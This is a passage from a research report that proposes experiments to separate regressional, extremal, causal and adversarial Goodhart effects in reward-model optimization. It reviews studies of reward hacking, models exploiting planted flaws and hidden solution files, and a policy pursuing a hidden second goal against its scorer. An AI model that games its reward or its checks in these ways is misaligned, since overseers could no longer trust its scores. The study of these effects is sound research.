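In the simplest regressional experiment, the experimenter adds random numbers of known variance to the gold score and runs best-of-n with the sum as the proxy, without training a reward model. If gold scores are normally distributed, the gold reward should rise at the slope already calculated for α and never fall. A fall or a clearly different slope would refute the prediction. But the prediction is mostly mathematics, and only the shape of the gold distribution is in doubt. Aouad and colleagues compared the gold scores on four prompts to a normal distribution and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails.

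A more informative test would add noise to the scores of a trained reward model whose gold curve already rises and falls. Let κ be the correlation between the original scores and the noisy ones. By this report's calculation, if the original scores are roughly normal and the gold reward is a quadratic function of them, the noise multiplies α by κ and β by κ². Noise that doubles the variance of the scores makes κ² one half, so α falls to 71% of its original value and β to 50%. The peak, at d = α/2β, then occurs at about twice the original KL, and its height, α²/4β, hardly changes.

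The pairing that Gao and colleagues propose, taken literally, implies a different result. If noise affects only α, the peak should come earlier and be half as high. The experiment would therefore distinguish two versions of the regressional reading. It would have taken almost no extra compute in 2022, because it only requires re-ranking answers that both models have already scored.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, came closer to this than anyone else discussed so far. They explicitly named the regressional category, derived a curve from it, and compared the curve with measurements. They trained ten reward models on data with different fractions of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. The curve relates each proxy's accuracy to the fraction of its predicted reward that is real. If the noise is independent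 and normal, that fraction is the ρ² of the Gaussian identity.

The measured best-of-n results included outliers. The gold reward hardly fell when the model trained on clean labels served as gold, but it fell noticeably for almost every proxy when a model trained with 15% flipped labels did. Normally distributed noise can't explain this difference, whichever of the two models is noisier.

Wen and colleagues suggest that other Goodhart effects may be responsible. A failed prediction from one category became possible evidence for the others, though nobody had used the other categories to predict anything. A stricter test would have required them to state beforehand which category would dominate and what shape the curve would then take.

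For the extremal category, the experimenter could train proxies on as many comparisons as a proxy trained on the full range of answers, but leave out every answer that an earlier proxy ranked in the top 1/N for its prompt. The winner of best-of-n falls in the missing range with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, which is about 10% when n is a tenth of N and 63% when n equals N. With N = 100, the gold curve should roughly match the full-range proxy's up to n = 10, then separate from it by n = 100. With N = 1,000, the curves should roughly match up to n = 100 and separate by n = 1,000. If they separated at the same n for every N, the missing answers couldn't be the cause.

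The prediction is about where the curves separate, because the category doesn't determine whether the gold reward then falls or levels off. Both proxies would also need to be equally accurate on ordinary answers. Otherwise, the experiment would change the noise as well as the range.

A related result in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that the effect is real. The method repeatedly retrains the reward model on existing comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. This significantly improved summaries and chatbot answers. Extra labels can't explain the improvement, because the method doesn't collect any.

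### A marker and a second goal

An experiment could isolate causal Goodhart by adding a meaningless marker, such as a fixed closing phrase, to some of the answers used to fine-tune the initial policy. The phrase would appear in 70% of answers with above-median gold scores and 30% of the rest. The proxy would reward only the phrase, and a program would remove it before the gold model scored each answer.

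If the policy reproduces this pattern exactly, selecting marked answers raises the gold reward by 0.32 standard deviations, by this report's calculation, because most of them come from the better half. Pasting the phrase into existing answers doesn't change the gold reward. The design guarantees both results, but the effect of reinforcement learning is an open question. If it only reweights the policy's answers, the gain should stay at 0.32, but if it teaches the policy to add the phrase to everything, the gain should disappear. A prediction based on the causal category would have to be that the gain falls well below 0.32, and it would be wrong if the gain stayed there.

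A fixed phrase can also be added or removed without changing the rest of the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses a language model to rewrite answers, warns that changing one attribute can accidentally change unrelated ones. Even so, researchers do use edited pairs to study natural biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built pairs that isolate one bias at a time and measured how often reward models and people disagreed about them. Fine-tuning the reward models on such pairs reduced the average disagreement by 6.9%.

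The adversarial experiment would need a policy with a known second goal W that is harmless and easy to count, such as mentioning a certain fictional town. The experimenter would compare four versions of the policy, with and without the goal, and with and without a description of how the scorer works. If the policy behaves like the agent in Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, high-scoring answers should serve W more than typical answers, mainly when the policy has both the goal and the description. If the description made no difference, the prediction would fail. The category doesn't specify the size of the effect.

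The first three experiments were feasible in 2022 with ordinary fine-tuning and stored scores. Researchers could also have planted a second goal, but the policy must be able to use what it reads about its scorer, and Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies. Newer models can exploit planted weaknesses. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four kinds of exploit in games, and models reliably won more often after reading a hidden solution file, though planted bugs helped less consistently. An adversarial experiment would also have to vary the motive to cheat, since these games vary only the opportunity.

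### Scoring against a fitted curve

Passing one of these tests wouldn't be enough to show that the taxonomy improves predictions, because a curve fitted without it might predict the result equally well. A forecaster using the taxonomy and one using only such a curve should both commit to their predictions in advance and be scored only on data neither has seen.

The two-coefficient law for best-of-n is a hard baseline to beat because it is so flexible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four courses that true reward can take under optimization: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. R = d(α − βd) can produce all four, depending on the signs of α and β. The taxonomy can improve on the law only by ruling out an outcome that the law allows.

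The extremal experiment might be scored as follows, using made-up numbers. Suppose a proxy trained on the full range gave α = 1 and β = 0.25. If α is regressional and β extremal, narrowing the range should change only β. Two forecasters see the narrow-range proxy's gold reward at n = 10 and n = 100, measured with an error of about 0.02 at each point, and must forecast it at n = 60,000. One fits both coefficients, while the other relies on the taxonomy to keep α at 1 and fits only β.

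| What narrowing really does | Actual gold reward | Forecast with both coefficients fitted | Forecast with α kept at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises β to 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Lowers α to 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

In the first case, the taxonomy reduces the forecasting error from 0.15 to about 0.03, because fitting only one coefficient makes the forecast less sensitive to measurement error. In the second case, it increases the error from 0.15 to 0.28. A single forecast could succeed by luck, so the final score should average squared errors over many ranges and random seeds.

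A third forecaster should keep α constant in every experiment because that is the simplest assumption. Gao and colleagues found that a constant α worked for reinforcement learning across reward model sizes, and they didn't need the taxonomy to notice it. The taxonomy deserves credit only if someone using it can correctly predict when α will change.

By 2026 it would also have other competition. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines how proxy rank is related to true quality at the top of a fixed pool of answers. It separates the question of whether the proxy misleads there from the question of how many samples it takes to get there, and uses held-out data to validate a rule for the number of samples.

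### Seven planted flaws

The most thorough experiment with planted flaws doesn't use Garrabrant's categories. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can calculate exactly which features mattered and score an explanation by the features it cites. This score takes the place of the gold reward.

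The researchers then built verifiers with seven kinds of flaw and measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. Next, they trained the model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Final true score |
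|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
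| Uses an outdated policy | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Training with the two verifiers that don't penalize irrelevant features led the model to pad its explanations. In one run, the number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted this before the first such run, but they have no timestamp to prove it.

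Misreading features at random is the closest of these flaws to regressional Goodhart, yet at rates of 15% and 30% the model ended up worse than it started. Selecting on a true score plus independent, normal noise can't make a model worse. But the misreadings aren't that kind of noise, and the damage also depended on the training algorithm. With an earlier, less stable setup, the 15% run fell to about 0.08, and even one run with the exact verifier fell to 0.40.

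The verifier that checks only the decision does not clearly fit any category in the taxonomy. Almost every explanation reached the right decision and received the same perfect score, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Other work has found noisy verifiers less harmful. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming problems with language models as judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model scored 0.869, compared with 0.884 using the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its real score peaked early and then declined. Each result comes from a single run. Arunkumar and colleagues also point out that misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of explanations, which is much worse than a 15% error rate on final answers.

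They fitted a formula to finished runs in which damage is proportional to the selection error times the share of training steps that teach the model anything. The slope was 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. They then committed to predictions before repeating the work with different software and a second model family, where the slopes dropped to 0.57 and 0.18. Verifiers that overrate explanations still did more damage per unit of selection error, but the size of the difference was too uncertain to confirm. On the five-step scale, the replication reproduced the comparison between conditions but not the parameter values.

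Of the replication predictions that could be scored, nine held, six failed and one held only within noise. The failures included several claims about why the damage was so much smaller the second time. The taxonomy has no comparable record showing which of its claims failed.

### Effects that occur together

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, could separate the four effects even if they often occur together. Agricultural researchers used this design to separate the effects of fertilizer and water. It also directly measures interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

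The following table applies this to noise and range and gives the gold reward at n = 60,000. It uses the made-up coefficients from the scoring example and enough added noise to make κ² one half.

| | Full range | Narrow range | Cost of narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Added noise | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Noise helps here because it slows an optimization that has already gone past its peak. It also halves the loss from narrowing. With an interaction this large, the extremal part of a loss has no unique size, so dividing one observed decline into four shares would be arbitrary. The effects are still separable for prediction, because someone who knows κ can forecast all four numbers from the two in the top row and the coefficients behind them.

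*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) already has a factorial design. It trained proxies on four amounts of data, from 10,000 to 80,000 examples, with either clean labels or 25% label noise. A gold model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was worse with noisy labels and with less data. This doesn't contradict the table, because label noise changes what a reward model learns, while noise added to its scores doesn't.

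These data would allow a further test. This report calculates that if a quarter of the labels are wrong, each comparison carries roughly a quarter as much information about a close preference as a correctly labeled one. A proxy trained on 80,000 noisy examples should then produce about the same gold curve as one trained on 20,000 clean ones. If it did worse, label noise would be causing some harm beyond reducing the effective amount of data.

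Testing one factor at a time can be misleading. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated spurious features, and that correcting one redirects optimization to the others. If length and flattery can replace each other in this way, removing either alone may change little, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would reveal the effect.

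A full design would switch each of the four Goodhart factors on or off, giving 16 combinations. With eight random seeds each, that is 128 training runs. A typical run took Arunkumar and colleagues 75 minutes on a laptop, so all 128 would take about a week, although the adversarial factor would probably need a larger model.
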